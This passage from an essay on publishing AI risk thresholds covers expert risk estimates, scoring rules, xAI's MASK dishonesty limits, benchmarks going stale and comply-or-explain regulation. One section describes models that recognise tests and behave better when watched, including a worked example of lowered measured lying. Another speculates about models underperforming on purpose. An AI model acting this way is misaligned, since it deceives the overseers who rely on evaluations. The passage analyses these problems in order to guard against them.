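Small disagreements become large when the factors are multiplied. If AI raises each of the four factors by 10%, the expected loss rises by a factor of $1.1^4 \approx 1.5$. If it raises each by 30%, the factor is $1.3^4 \approx 2.9$. Two experts with these estimates would differ by only 20 percentage points on each factor, but one would put the increase below a twofold limit and the other above it.

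The experts' answers varied much more than this. They disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of groups and the damage, and more so as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert, who apparently hadn't considered the starting figure, gave a value three times lower. In the combined result, a few very bad outcomes pulled the average loss above the loss in at least three quarters of the simulations. Whether a model passes could therefore depend on whether the limit applies to the average loss or the typical loss.

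Asking experts is slow, since this one scenario needed 50 estimates from each. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five different experts. On the ransom scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also produced two scenarios in which current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers thought this was partly because the AI model had given narrower ranges than the starting estimates.

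Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. An earlier and smaller study of the same kind, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), suggested using its results only as indicative estimates. The figures are still useful because critics can see which factor they disagree with and by how much. That is a good argument for publishing risk estimates, but it does not justify blocking a release because one estimate is slightly above a limit. Most of the risk threshold proposals described earlier don't call for that.

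### What to publish besides the number

A cut-off of 60% means little until readers know how the developer will apply it. They first need to know the scoring rule, including how it counts refusals, cheating and partial answers. The developer should set the rule before the test and explain any change. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after the sessions had ended but before they knew which results came from which group, and they reported the change. When more than one scoring rule is reasonable, the developer can publish the result under each, as METR does, provided it said beforehand which result it would compare with the cut-off.

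Readers also need to know how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, including the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, and whether the model was a version trained not to refuse. The developer should compare this setup with what the attacker in the scenario could do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists proper elicitation, consistent testing, and analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty among the conditions for a valid result.

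For the last of these, the developer should publish the interval with the score and state which end of it the rule uses. If the rule requires the upper end to be below the cut-off, uncertainty counts against the developer, which then has a reason to pay for a larger test. Using the score alone leaves everyone else with the risk that the true value is above the cut-off. Requiring the upper end to be below the cut-off seems better for a danger like a biological attack, but a regulator could reasonably use the score alone for a less serious harm, or where a larger test is impossible.

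Scores close to the cut-off need their own rule because developers have the most discretion over them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that closeness to a threshold may call for deeper testing, such as following a set of questions with a trial involving people. Anthropic added protections when Opus 4 came close to its limit, but had not promised to. A developer could commit in advance to keeping the stronger safeguards in place until further tests are finished.

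The developer should also commit to combining new results with old ones. Under the lenient rule, a model with a true rate of 65% has nearly a one in five chance of scoring below 60% on 50 questions. If the developer may try three new sets of 50 and rely on the lowest score, the chance rises to almost a half. If the three sets were combined into one 150-question test, the same model would score below 60% only about one time in ten.

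## Whether published thresholds would be gamed

A common worry is that published thresholds would encourage developers to game their tests, for example by testing a model three times and relying on the lowest score. A developer that does this hasn't falsified anything, but its result means less than it seems to. The worry rests on Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

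This happens because a score depends on several things, and people usually care about only one of them. The hypothetical developer's uplift score of 1.8 depends on how much the model would help an attacker, but also on how well the testers coached the volunteers and which tools the comparison group had. If a lower score means an earlier release, the developer has a reason to change whichever of these is easiest to change.

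### Ways to meet a number without reducing the risk

The developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Suppose the model can answer 70% of laboratory troubleshooting questions, the cut-off is 60%, and the developer has seen 200 of the 500 questions in the test. If it trains the model to get all 200 wrong and changes nothing else, the score falls to

$$\frac{0 \times 200 + 0.7 \times 300}{500} = 42\%.$$

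The model now passes, but an attacker with a new question would still get the right answer 70% of the time.

A developer could game a published threshold by testing many versions of the model and reporting only one, or by making little effort to elicit the model's best performance. Weak elicitation is particularly hard to prove, because testers can always try something else and even an honest team has to stop somewhere.

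An easier way to game a threshold is to choose a favorable comparison group. If the comparison group in the invented trial could also use an older AI model, and averaged 35 instead of 25, the uplift would fall from 1.8 to about 1.3 without any change to the new model. Comparisons with other AI models raise a similar problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 53% on a set of hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. It concludes that Grok 4.20 does not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because the model does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities. That is reasonable if attackers can already use the better models, but it allows risk to increase gradually over several releases.

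Finally, the developer could run the test honestly but set the limit just beyond the score it expects, for example at 2.0 if it expects 1.8. Better testing would not expose this, because nothing is wrong with the test.

### Five runs and one report

Repeated testing lets a developer exploit ordinary measurement error. Suppose a model is really too capable for its limit, but its scores vary enough that it has a 30% chance of passing on any one run. If the developer runs the test five times, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

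$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

The developer could then publish a genuine score from one run, and a reader who did not know about the other four runs would be badly misled.

A stated number of runs and a fixed reporting rule remove this advantage. The table compares the risky model with a safer one that has a 90% chance of passing each run.

| Rule | Risky model passes | Safer model passes |
|---|---|---|
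| One run | 30% | 90% |
| Best of five runs | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of five runs | 16% | 99% |
| All five runs | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring three passes out of five is more accurate than a single run for both models. Requiring all five would rarely let the risky model through, but would also hold back the safer one about two times in five.

A developer could still test versions privately first. If it tried five equally risky versions and entered the one that scored best in an official test with new questions, that version would again have a 30% chance of passing a single run, because it had scored best only by luck. The official test therefore needs new questions and someone other than the developer to count the runs, including any the developer abandons.

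Companies have tested selectively when a good ranking was at stake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test several versions privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that training on data from the leaderboard could produce a relative improvement of up to 112% in a model's performance on similar questions. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

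The study did not cover safety tests, where a developer facing a capability limit wants a low score rather than the high score companies want on a leaderboard. But picking the most favorable of many runs works equally well for either aim, and a delayed release could cost a company more than a lower ranking would.

### xAI's limits and the scores that followed

xAI is a useful case because it published numerical limits and then a series of scores to compare with them. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. It must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI (2025) kept both limits in its December revision.

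MASK compares a model's answer when lying is advantageous with its answer when asked separately what it believes. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of 1,000 questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | With an instruction to be honest |
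| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Without the software it normally works in |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Apparently no instruction to be honest |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | After training to be honest |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified version of MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | Obvious role-play no longer counted as lying |

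Grok Code Fast 1 was well over the limit six days after the date of the framework, but xAI released it anyway. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) explains that the model was for programming and that xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That may be a good reason, but the framework had no exception for programming models, and xAI did not mention the limit when it gave the score.

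Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit only when it answered without reasoning first. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a few sentences telling the model to be truthful cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. xAI wrote in one part of the card that the model's standing instructions did not include such sentences, but in another that it had adopted this protection. xAI published the rates both with and without the sentences, but a less candid developer could have tested the model with them and sold it without them, because the framework did not specify which instructions to use in the test.

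Grok 4.1 came closest to the 50% limit, at 49% with reasoning. The model therefore met xAI's published condition in xAI's own test. An honest developer's score can also fall just below a limit, so the result does not show that xAI aimed for 49%. It is also weak evidence that the true rate is below 50%. Sampling error on 1,000 questions is about three percentage points either way, so a repeat could easily have exceeded the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training reduced lying, but it gives no score from before the training, and both of the model's scores were higher than Grok 4's.

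A pass also shows little about how honest a model is, because a model that lies on 499 of the 1,000 questions passes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues), which introduced the test, reported that models lied 20% to 60% of the time under pressure, so most of that range was already below xAI's limit. A model can lower its rate without telling the truth more often, because an evasive answer does not count as a lie. If a model that lies on 490 questions learned to answer 200 of them evasively, its rate would fall from 49% to 29%.

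The commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, gaming is a secondary problem, because even an honest pass would offer little reassurance about the danger the limit was meant to address. It is also unclear whether xAI chose the limit before it knew the model's score, because it last updated the framework and the Grok 4 card on the same day.

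The limit on restricted queries was harder to check. xAI reported that Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of direct biology queries, which is below the limit of 1 in 20, but 20% of those that included an attempt to manipulate the system. The framework did not specify whether the limit covered queries with such attempts. The model may also refuse queries that the filter misses, so these figures could overstate how many it answers. The model cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.20 gave no error rates for the filter.

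A developer can also choose which tests have thresholds. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed a placeholder threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test, giving 15% as an example and noting that experts averaged 22.1%. The August framework still listed the test but set no threshold for it. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions without its safeguards, though the draft's 15% may have been meant for a model with safeguards.

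Later changes make the scores difficult to compare. xAI did not explain how it had modified MASK for Grok 4.20, or whether it had retested Grok 4 before comparing the two scores. For Grok 4.6, it stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. This was sensible, but nobody can tell how much of the fall to 1.9% came from the change in scoring. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also lists a correction to the MASK result, made five days after release, but does not give the original figure. By then, xAI (2026) had adopted a new framework, introduced in June, that refers to risk tiers, safety margins and overall judgement but no longer contains a numerical limit.

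### Whether publication adds to the problem

Publishing a limit adds little to gaming, because the developer already knows its own limit. A developer with a secret limit can use all the same methods, and can also move the limit unnoticed after seeing the score. Outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had crossed xAI's limit only because xAI had published the limit.

Publishing a threshold can still increase the pressure to game it. Staff have more reason to look for a favourable test set-up when missing the target can lead to bad press or a penalty, rather than just internal criticism. The pressure would be greatest if a law required developers to stay below the number, which is a reason to settle the testing rules before attaching penalties to the result. Keeping the number secret would remove some of the pressure, but also much of the accountability.

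Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests relied on recognising the test, so keeping the emissions limit secret would probably not have prevented it. The cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official test, and ran the full pollution controls only then. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

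Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests because the test procedure was predictable. Keeping the legal limit secret would not have stopped it, since the company only had to program its cars to detect the test and run as cleanly as possible until it ended. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to uncover the cheating by measuring emissions on the road, and they could tell that the results were too high because the limit was public.

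Publishing a cut-off is therefore quite different from publishing the test questions, because a developer can train on the questions but learns nothing about them from knowing that the cut-off is 60%. MASK published 1,000 scenarios, which lets outsiders repeat the test but also means that developers can train on the scenarios, deliberately or by accident. For its restricted queries, xAI published the limit and kept the questions private. That seems better, but xAI had helped write the questions, so they were not secret from the company being tested.

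### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. xAI acknowledged in both of its 2025 frameworks that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour, "intentionally or unintentionally".

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. In one run, the rate at which a model expressed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, though a single run can't establish how common such a rise is. The measure also misses any awareness that a model does not put into words. xAI acknowledged this limitation when it reported a rate of 9% across its audits of Grok 4.20.

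A simple calculation shows how recognition could distort a score. Suppose a model lies on 10% of questions when it recognises a test and on 60% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 40% of the questions as part of a test. Its measured rate of lying is

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 60\% = 40\%,$$

which would be below xAI's limit, although the rate in ordinary use is 60%. If a later version recognised 70% of the questions, the measured rate would fall to 25%. The developer could honestly report a large improvement when the model had become better only at spotting tests.

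Keeping the cut-off secret would not stop a model from gaming a test by behaving well whenever it detects one, because the model does not need the cut-off to do so. Secrecy might help if a model deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous abilities, since it could use a published cut-off in its training data to work out how low to score. That is speculative for now, and it would be a better reason to make tests hard to recognise than to hide every threshold.

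### Making a limit harder to game

The most direct defence against training towards a test is to hold some items back. In the earlier example, the model correctly answered none of the 200 questions that the developer had seen and 70% of the other 300. An assessor who compared the two results would notice the problem immediately. But held-out items have to stay secret, and a developer that runs the test on its own computers can record the questions. An assessor therefore needs a secure way to run them, or a supply of new ones. Even new items don't help if the model recognises that they are part of a test, or if the testers don't elicit its full ability.

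Independent testing can deal with more of the problems, as long as the assessor decides how many runs to do, how to elicit the model's abilities and what the comparison group may use. xAI gave outside testers an early version of Grok 4.20 to check its refusals and its tendency to deceive. Early access gives a company time to fix what the testers find, but the results may not apply to the version it releases, so the assessor should repeat at least the decisive tests on that version. The assessor should also be free to publish without the developer's approval. METR needed that approval for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some laws provide for outside audits, which could help.

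Using several measures makes it harder to improve a score without reducing the risk. Under a rule based only on MASK, Grok 4.20 would have counted as safer than Grok 4, because its dishonesty rate was 27%, compared with 43% for Grok 4. But in xAI's automated audit, the rate at which it cooperated with misuse when its instructions encouraged this was 32%, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed this increase to the model's greater willingness to follow instructions, and suggested that the same change might explain the lower dishonesty rate.

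More tests also mean more false alarms. If a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests, its chance of failing at least one is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. This is another reason to state in advance how the results combine. Five tests that share a weakness, such as being easy to recognise, may be little better than one.

Better testing can't fix a limit that was too lenient to begin with. An independent laboratory with new questions and a fixed number of runs might well have confirmed that Grok 4.1 lied slightly less than half the time, but xAI would still have had to justify separately why half was an acceptable rate.

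## How thresholds go out of date

xAI's limit on lying may have been too lenient from the start, but even a sensible limit can go out of date. Models can reach the top of the test behind it, or the test questions can leak or turn out to be faulty. The tools that a developer uses for comparison can become obsolete. The danger can also grow because attackers have changed, even if the model has not. Each problem needs its own repair, since a harder test does nothing about a rise in the number of attackers.

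### Magic's 50% trigger

Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, tied its safety testing to a public benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* describes it as a test of whether models can write programs that solve competition problems. Under Magic's policy, if one of its models scores above 50% at the end of a training run, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned protections to the policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. An early edition of METR's survey of safety frameworks linked to the policy in October 2024, and METR still quoted the 50% trigger in December 2025.

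Current models easily exceed 50%. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its MAI-Thinking-1 scored 87.7% on version 6 of the benchmark. That model has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but much smaller models also exceed 50%. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports 67.9% for a model with 14 billion parameters, trained for four days on 48 processors. The freely available model that Nous Research started from had already scored 60.8%.

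These scores are not strictly comparable with Magic's trigger, because the wording METR quotes doesn't specify a version of the benchmark. The problems Nous Research used date from August 2024 to May 2025, so the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include some of them. But neither point is likely to explain how a small model could score well above 50%.

Magic's threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench is out of date. METR groups Magic with companies that planned to start intensive testing only when their models approached the frontier, and a score of 50% no longer indicates that a model is close to it. Stanford AIMS Lab still lists the benchmark as unsaturated, meaning that it can distinguish strong models from weaker ones.

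The trigger has at least become more cautious with age. Almost any competitive programming model that Magic trained today would set it off, so the company would need to have its tests ready. But the trigger could also halt work on a small and probably harmless model, which gives Magic a reason to raise it. The policy allows this if public evidence emerges that models above the threshold can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Magic's board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers. The evidence requirement seems good because it calls for evidence of safety, not merely evidence that everyone else's models have passed 50% too.

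### Tests that models have outgrown

A threshold for ruling out a danger stops being useful once every new model scores above it. The developer then needs other evidence that its models don't pose that danger.

Thresholds can go out of date quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the 43 problems in a corrected set (97.6%). If a developer had chosen 50% as a distant warning level at the launch, a model would have passed it within about 14 months. The test also can't measure how much better Astra's successor is, because only one problem is left to solve.

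By February 2026, Anthropic's quick biological tests were no longer reassuring, and the company came to rely more on exercises with specialists. For Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated how long the specialists' work would take without the model. Unlike a percentage of correct answers, this estimate has no maximum, so it can keep rising as models improve, but it depends heavily on the graders' judgement.

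### Leaked and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

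The two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Flawed checks affect 82 problems (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly but had never seen the checks might score only about 84%. If a developer had treated any score below 90% as reassuring, that model could have passed as safe. Leaked problems push scores up, because a model can remember an answer that it couldn't have worked out, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

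Scores from before and after a test is corrected aren't directly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. The corrections can't account for most of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model as good as Astra would have scored more than 50% in 2025. But corrections alone could easily explain a smaller change in scores.

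### Old baselines and new attackers

Several thresholds use the tools of a particular year as a baseline. According to METR, OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy compared full access to a model with "2023-level online resources", as METR noted in its March 2025 edition.

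Comparing every model with the tools available in a fixed year prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the best tools already available. Each model is well below a limit of 2.0 when the developer compares it with the tools of its own time. But compared with the tools that existed before the first model, the third model gives an uplift of $1.3^3 \approx 2.2$, which is over the limit.

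A fixed baseline year such as 2021 gets harder to use as time passes. Members of a fair comparison group would have to avoid the AI-written answers in search results and forget anything they had already learned from AI. Eventually every competent model exceeds the threshold, including ones anyone can download. Exceeding it then shows that the world has changed since 2021, but gives little guidance on whether one more model would increase the risk.

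A threshold can also age when only the attackers change. The invented developer assumed that ten groups a year attempt an attack, which allowed an uplift of 2.0. If the number of groups rises to thirty, the same risk threshold allows only

$$u = 1 + \frac{1/10{,}000}{30 \times 1/100{,}000} \approx 1.33.$$

The model that scored 1.8 was below the old limit and is well above the new one, although nobody has changed it. Cheaper laboratory equipment would have a similar effect by raising each group's chance of success. Better software that improves an existing model's performance would too.

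Few developers promise to watch for such changes. Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the twelve companies at 10% or less on monitoring risk factors outside their own models, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of drawing out a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because its framework refers to using model-independent information. Meta got 25% for acknowledging that lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse.

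### How long a limit lasts

A developer can estimate how often it needs to review a limit if it knows how fast capability is growing. Suppose the length of task that a model can complete doubles every $d$ months. Over $T$ months, it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}.$$

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/4} = 8$ between annual reviews. If today's model can complete two-hour tasks and the developer sets a limit at 16 hours, a new model will reach the limit by the next review.

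The figure of four months comes from several estimates. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, but at about 196 days, more than twice as long, for the whole period since 2019. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and in June Anthropic wrote that the doubling took roughly four months. The Institute also used METR's measurements, so its agreement with the others is weaker evidence than it looks.

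| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Time to reach a limit at eight times today's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times | 9 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 12 months |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times | 19 months |

The growth rate can also change after a developer sets a schedule. METR's measure began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A 40% speed-up would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, so the measure would multiply by 5.3 in a year instead of 3.3.

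I would not put much weight on the exact intervals, and the trend may not hold for other dangers.

METR does not consider its measurements reliable above 16 hours, and they mostly cover software tasks. Nobody has shown that models' ability to help with a biological weapon doubles at the same pace.

A model reaching a threshold doesn't mean the threshold has failed, but it causes problems if nobody has decided what should happen next. G42 has promised to define a more advanced threshold, with stronger protections, whenever a model reaches an existing one. Other companies rely mainly on regular reviews of their models or of the framework itself. METR quoted these arrangements in December 2025.

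| Company | When it tests or retests models | When it reviews the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least every six months | Every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | No interval given |
| Google DeepMind | When a new version is materially more capable | At least once a year |
| OpenAI | For each new frontier model and for significant changes | At least once a year |
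| Amazon | Before major updates | At least once a year |

Frequent testing does not make up for infrequent reviews of the framework. A company that tests every model but reconsiders its thresholds only once a year could test several generations of models against a limit that no longer makes sense.

### Corrections and retreats

Reviews give companies a chance to fix old thresholds, but also to weaken them. Two of the twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. Both made some commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification.

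In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It had also dropped specific capability thresholds that appeared in the earlier version, after its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for hacking. But the February document was a draft, so xAI could reasonably say it had never adopted those terms.

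Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to "substantially accelerating" progress, for example to twice the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the doubling and the dates, and referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". The new wording is equally consistent with a good reason for the change, such as difficulty in measuring the earlier rates, and with the company wanting more freedom as its models approached a doubling.

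Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, and that some changes reflect learning. Outsiders need a change log to identify these cases. A useful log would give the old and new wording, the date, the reason, and which test results the company had already seen. For example, if Google DeepMind had written that it could not reconstruct progress in 2020, other researchers could have checked whether that was plausible. A company can still give a false reason, but a specific one gives outsiders something to disprove. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 no longer included its promise to pause, which Stelling and colleagues cite as proof that companies can be this open. European and Californian rules now also require companies to give reasons for some changes.

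### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to give each threshold an expiry date. An annual review leaves the old limit in force if the company is late or changes nothing, whereas an expired limit forces a decision. If the best model's level doubles every four months, a limit set at eight times today's level would still be almost three times the best model's level when it expired after six months. But good evidence takes time to collect. The sessions in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and the results appeared only the following year. A developer with a six-month deadline might have to renew its limit on much thinner evidence. Someone also has to decide what applies if the deadline passes. If no limit applies, the company can simply wait for the old one to expire, but a ban on releases could hold up a harmless model because of missed paperwork.

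Thresholds that move with a baseline need less maintenance. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. One of its conditions for treating a model as safe is that the model stays below a general capability threshold, which indicates that it is behind the frontier. Magic's policy has a fixed trigger, but it also requires the company to test any model that exceeds the current frontier in programming before releasing it. If this relative rule were the only one, a model that scored 85% on LiveCodeBench would not have to be tested as long as a competitor's scored 88%, even if both were dangerous.

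G42 avoids part of this problem by comparing its model with another organisation's model that evaluators have definitively found to be below the threshold, not simply with the best model available. If G42's model scores lower on relevant benchmarks, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too. G42 still depends on the other organisation's tests, and a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

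A developer could instead review its limits whenever capability has risen by a set amount. This handles sudden jumps better than a calendar does, but the amount has to suit the pace of progress. If Naver measured performance by the length of tasks, and that length doubled every four months, a sixfold rise would take about ten months, so the three-monthly evaluation would always come first. Naver suggests computing power as an indicator, which may grow at a different rate. A trigger can also stop working when scores approach the test's maximum. If a developer had promised a review after a ten-point rise on FrontierMath Tier 4, no model could trigger it once another had scored 97.6%, because only 2.4 points would remain. A trigger therefore needs a calendar date as a backstop, as Naver's has, and a test on which scores can still rise enough to set it off.

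Reporting old and new thresholds side by side is the best way to show that a developer has loosened them. The hypothetical developer might replace its troubleshooting test with a harder one and set a new threshold.

| | Old test, cut-off 60% | New test, cut-off 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 58% | 31% |
| New model | 70% | 38% |

A reader who saw only the new model's 38% would think it had passed. The full table shows that the model is well over the old limit. The table also suggests that the new limit of 40% is more lenient, because a model just below the old limit scored only 31% on the new test.

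To produce this table, the developer has to run both tests on both models. That is cheap for a set of questions but expensive for a trial with volunteers, and impossible if the previous model is no longer available. The old test may also be misleading, because if its questions have leaked, the new model's 70% could partly reflect memorized answers. An honest correction would then look as if the developer were backing away from its threshold. The developer could report both results for one or two releases, then drop the old test and publish its evidence of the leak.

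## Comply or explain as a middle course

Under comply or explain, an organisation either follows a stated standard or publicly gives its reasons for departing from it. British stock-market rules have required this of listed companies for three decades, and a developer that retires an old test and publishes its reasons is doing the same thing voluntarily. The codes that use this rule were written for boards of directors, so applying it to AI thresholds extends it beyond its original purpose. But researchers have studied how often companies departed from the codes and how well they explained their reasons.

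### From the Cadbury report to today's code

In 1992, after several corporate scandals, a committee under the businessman Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of good practice for British listed companies. It recommended, for example, that the committee overseeing a company's audit include at least three non-executive directors, who have no part in running the business. The Cadbury committee wanted companies to state in their annual reports whether they followed the code and to give reasons where they did not, but it did not ask Parliament to make compliance compulsory. The London Stock Exchange made the statement a condition of listing.

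The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator, writes the current version, the UK Corporate Governance Code, which has 41 provisions. A company may depart from any provision, but the UK Listing Rules require it to disclose the departure, as Flockhart notes in *Corporate reporting*. A company therefore breaks a rule if it gives no reason, but generally not if it gives a poor one. Shareholders are supposed to deal with poor reasons by questioning the board, voting against directors or selling their shares. The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year and publishes examples of good and bad explanations.

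*More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, argued that this flexibility had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules could. This is plausible because a binding rule has to be one that nearly every company can meet, whereas a default can describe what most companies should do and let the rest explain why they depart from it.

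### How it differs from similar rules

Suppose a regulator sets a default cut-off of 2.0 for uplift, and the invented developer's next model scores 2.2. Four kinds of rule would each treat the model differently.

| Rule | What the developer must do | The model that scores 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | Stay at or below 2.0 | The developer may not release it |
| Bare disclosure | Publish the score | The developer may release it without giving a reason |
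| Comply or explain | Stay at or below 2.0, or publish its reasons for not doing so | The developer may release it if it gives reasons |
| Apply and explain | Describe how it put a principle into practice, such as "limit help to attackers" | The developer may release it if it can show how it applied the principle |

British companies already work under two of these rules. The UK code contains provisions as well as broad principles, and the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) describes the principles as "apply and explain". A company can't opt out of a principle but has a lot of freedom in how it applies it. Mondaq's *Corporate governance* notes that the Wates Principles, for large private companies, also use this approach.

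The Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity* argues that comply or explain is outdated and that companies should apply and explain the principles instead. For AI thresholds, this would give up the main advantage of comply or explain, because without a default number readers have nothing to compare with 2.2.

### What it could do for AI thresholds

The best argument for comply or explain is that it sets a default number without forcing developers to use it if it is wrong. The invented developer's threshold of 2.0 came from specialists' guesses. If a law made 2.0 binding and the guesses were wrong, the law would block harmless models or let dangerous ones through until someone amended it. Under comply or explain, a developer with better evidence could use 1.5 or 2.5 and publish that evidence.

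The rule would also show which developers have no threshold and which keep theirs secret, since both would have to say they were not complying and their reasons would differ.

Over time, a regulator could use the declarations to write a firmer standard. It could consider making the default binding if most developers met it easily. If many departed from it for the same good reason, the default would probably need rewriting.

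Comply or explain resembles the approach that Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend for regulating frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test models using a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty about what the regulator wants, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas principles adapt better. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. It expects the regime to become more rule-based as knowledge improves.

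They list seven assumptions behind this advice, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if the assumptions are wrong. Two of them fit comply or explain well. One is that safety practices are still immature, which is a reason not to make today's numbers binding. The other is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. For example, a regulator that couldn't have worked out the right cut-off might still recognise a bad argument for a cut-off of 2.5.

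Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. A developer would then have a reason to write a misleading explanation, and the regulator might not notice. Their proposal therefore depends on close oversight, and comply or explain would be much weaker if nobody checked the explanations.

A soft standard does not always become firmer. The Financial Conduct Authority, which makes the UK Listing Rules, had proposed to make disclosure under one of two new sustainability standards mandatory for listed companies. After consultation, it decided in 2026 to put all the disclosures on a comply-or-explain basis, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update*.

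### What British companies did

The most detailed evidence comes from the version of the code in force between the end of 1998 and 2004. In *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) checked each of 1,286 annual reports from 245 large non-financial companies against eight provisions. Companies complied in 8,712 of the 10,288 cases, or 84.7%.

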